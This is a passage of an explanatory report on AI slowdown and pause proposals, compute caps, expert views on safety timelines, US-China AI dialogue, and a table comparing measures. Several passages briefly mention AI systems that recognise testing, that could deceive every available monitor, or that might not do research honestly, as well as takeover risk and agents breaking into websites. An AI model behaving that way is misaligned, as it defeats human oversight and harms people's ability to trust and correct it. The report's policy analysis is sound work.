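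Other technologies offer little evidence that such jumps are common. One researcher looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped it and faster growth followed. The only clear example was the land speed record, which made no significant progress from 1939, when the war diverted industry, until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly over the next two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend.

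Temporary bans often become permanent or, like the moratorium on recombinant DNA, give way to strict rules. Investors and skilled people leave a field they expect governments to restrict, and may be slow to return. AI companies are also among the main buyers of advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve their products if AI development stopped.

These reasons are weaker for some current pause proposals. AI Futures Project's simplest option would reserve all of the companies' compute for customers. Chips would still be in demand, investors would still earn money, and the companies could resume research the day the rule ended. The lack of historical examples is also weak evidence, because governments have seldom paused a technology as valuable as AI and then removed every restriction.

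The most direct reply to the objection is to limit chip production too. MIRI's draft treaty would do this in part by restricting research on better chips and chip manufacturing. A government could also lift its limits gradually. Rodriguez describes a slowly rising ceiling on training compute, which would prevent a sudden jump even if companies had accumulated a lot of hardware. But the ceiling would have to rise more slowly than algorithms improved, or even fall, to keep effective compute from growing too fast. And a company that expected a rival to break the rules would press the government to lift the limits all at once.

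### What safety researchers could do with the time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith says that developing advanced AI safely requires people to be able to make each new level of capability safe, judge how risky the next step is, and hold back when safety requires it, which he calls "capability restraint". Restraint matters because safety work takes time, and if there is too little time at some stage, the next systems may destroy humanity. He says that people who consider this realistic but reject any serious restraint are in effect saying that, in such a situation, "our plan is to die".

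The argument is hard to rebut for anyone who accepts that such situations could arise. But it doesn't establish how much time is enough, and Carlsmith thinks restraint could easily do harm. Governments might concentrate power in a few hands, cede an advantage to authoritarian states, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. He is therefore most confident about "building the brakes", which means making sure people can restrain AI if stronger evidence of danger appears.

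Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland wants many years to make it very small. They disagree partly because they use different standards. In an AI Futures Project example, good regulation cuts the chance of a takeover from 75% to 40%, a large reduction that still leaves a terrible risk. But Amodei also wrote in November that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, so different standards don't fully explain the disagreement. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems help them.

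Neither shows how he arrived at his number of years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes Amodei as believing that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. That gives some support to Amodei's view for the next few models, but little reason to expect the same of systems far more capable than people. Lifland's position is the safer basis for planning because a government that prepares for a long slowdown can end it early, while one that prepares for a single year may be unable to extend it.

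The usefulness of a slowdown also depends heavily on whether safety researchers can learn what they need from existing models. Amodei, who in 2023 saw little use for a pause, now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could work productively for some time without stronger models. Astra's behaviour in tests gives them obvious problems to study, such as how to evaluate a model that recognises when it is being tested.

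Other problems may appear only in more capable models. Researchers can't yet study how a system behaves when it can reliably deceive every available monitor, and a method that works on today's models may fail on such a system. The longer a halt lasts at one level of capability, the less researchers are likely to learn from each additional month. This is a reason to advance in steps, with a long stop at each, instead of using all the time for a single halt at the beginning.

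Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". He thinks green-lighting would be much harder to organise between countries. International officials would have to judge whether a country's new model was safe, and they would probably need to learn about algorithms the country wanted to keep secret. Countries could begin with a halt and leave these questions for later. But restraint on algorithms is harder to verify than restraint on hardware, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape the agreement can do more. If the halt began to fail, governments might have to decide quickly which further steps were safe.

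AI systems might make each month of a slowdown more productive. Carlsmith considers this very important, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. The best-known evidence so far is an Anthropic project in which the company's models researched how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to weaker supervision, against 23% for two human researchers. Measuring this required a score for how well each attempt worked. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligent system will remain safe, so the result is more encouraging about well-defined research tasks than about the central problem.

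Even with a large speed-up, some work takes as long as before, such as waiting for a training run or an independent audit. Suppose a safety project takes 12 months and AI can do 80% of the work ten times as fast. The other 20% still takes 2.4 months, so the whole project takes about 3.4 months, which is only about three and a half times as fast as before. People would also have to check whether the AIs doing the research were working honestly, which they can hardly assume after the attack on Hugging Face.

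The public and its representatives also need time. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and a slowdown would give the public longer to deliberate. AI systems can summarise the arguments, but they can't make a legislature or a country decide ten times as fast.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If a slowdown has to last many years, the American lead is too short to allow it unless China slows down too. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that they used different names for the dialogue: the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both announced that the next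 exchange would take place by the end of November.

Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up the direct channel.

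Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account records Trump calling for cooperation on superintelligence, but describes no agreed safety mechanism. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

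Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls. The two aims are compatible in principle, but Chinese officials have reason to see a proposed slowdown as another way to keep China behind.

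The measures the governments have announced would not limit anyone's compute or research. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. An obvious candidate for sharing is an incident in which an AI agent breaks into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

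Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that present relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to make concessions. He still thinks talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. Talks could also help with any later slowdown, because a government that has learned to collect reports from its AI companies is better prepared to check what they are doing.

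### Measures compared

The delays in the table don't simply add up, because several of the measures would hold back the same research.

| Measure | How it gains time | Plausible delay | What the delay depends on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses training for a few weeks | Staff repair safeguards while large training runs wait | Days or weeks for the company, usually less for the world | Whether competitors also pause | Direct but partly unverified for the repairs; one group's model for the delay |
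| A wait of 60–90 days before new models help with research | Researchers have to use older AI systems | About two months until AI does all AI research | Whether the rule covers small upgrades | One group's model, with high uncertainty |
| A 15% cap on compute for capability research in the leading companies | Researchers can run fewer experiments | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Honest accounting, and China's pace | A rough estimate by the same group |
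| The United States halts alone | Chinese developers have less to copy | About a year until China catches up | Protection against theft | Informal estimates |
| A worldwide freeze on new chips, with research left free | Experiments get scarcer relative to the number of researchers | Algorithms about one year behind after three years, besides the lost growth in hardware | How much research depends on compute | An illustrative formula |
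| A worldwide training cap 100 times below the dangerous level | Dangerous training runs stay illegal until algorithms improve enough | One to four years | The rate of algorithmic progress, and hidden chips | Several studies, with widely differing results |
| A treaty that limits both chips and research | Developers have less hardware and fewer new methods | Possibly decades | American and Chinese agreement, and whether small groups can make the decisive discoveries | Arguments and partial precedents; nobody has tried it |
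| Early access to new models for defenders | Defenders repair software before attackers have an equally good model | Months of preparation, with no delay to AI itself | How soon others catch up, and who writes the patches | Good records of reported and patched flaws, but only for software |
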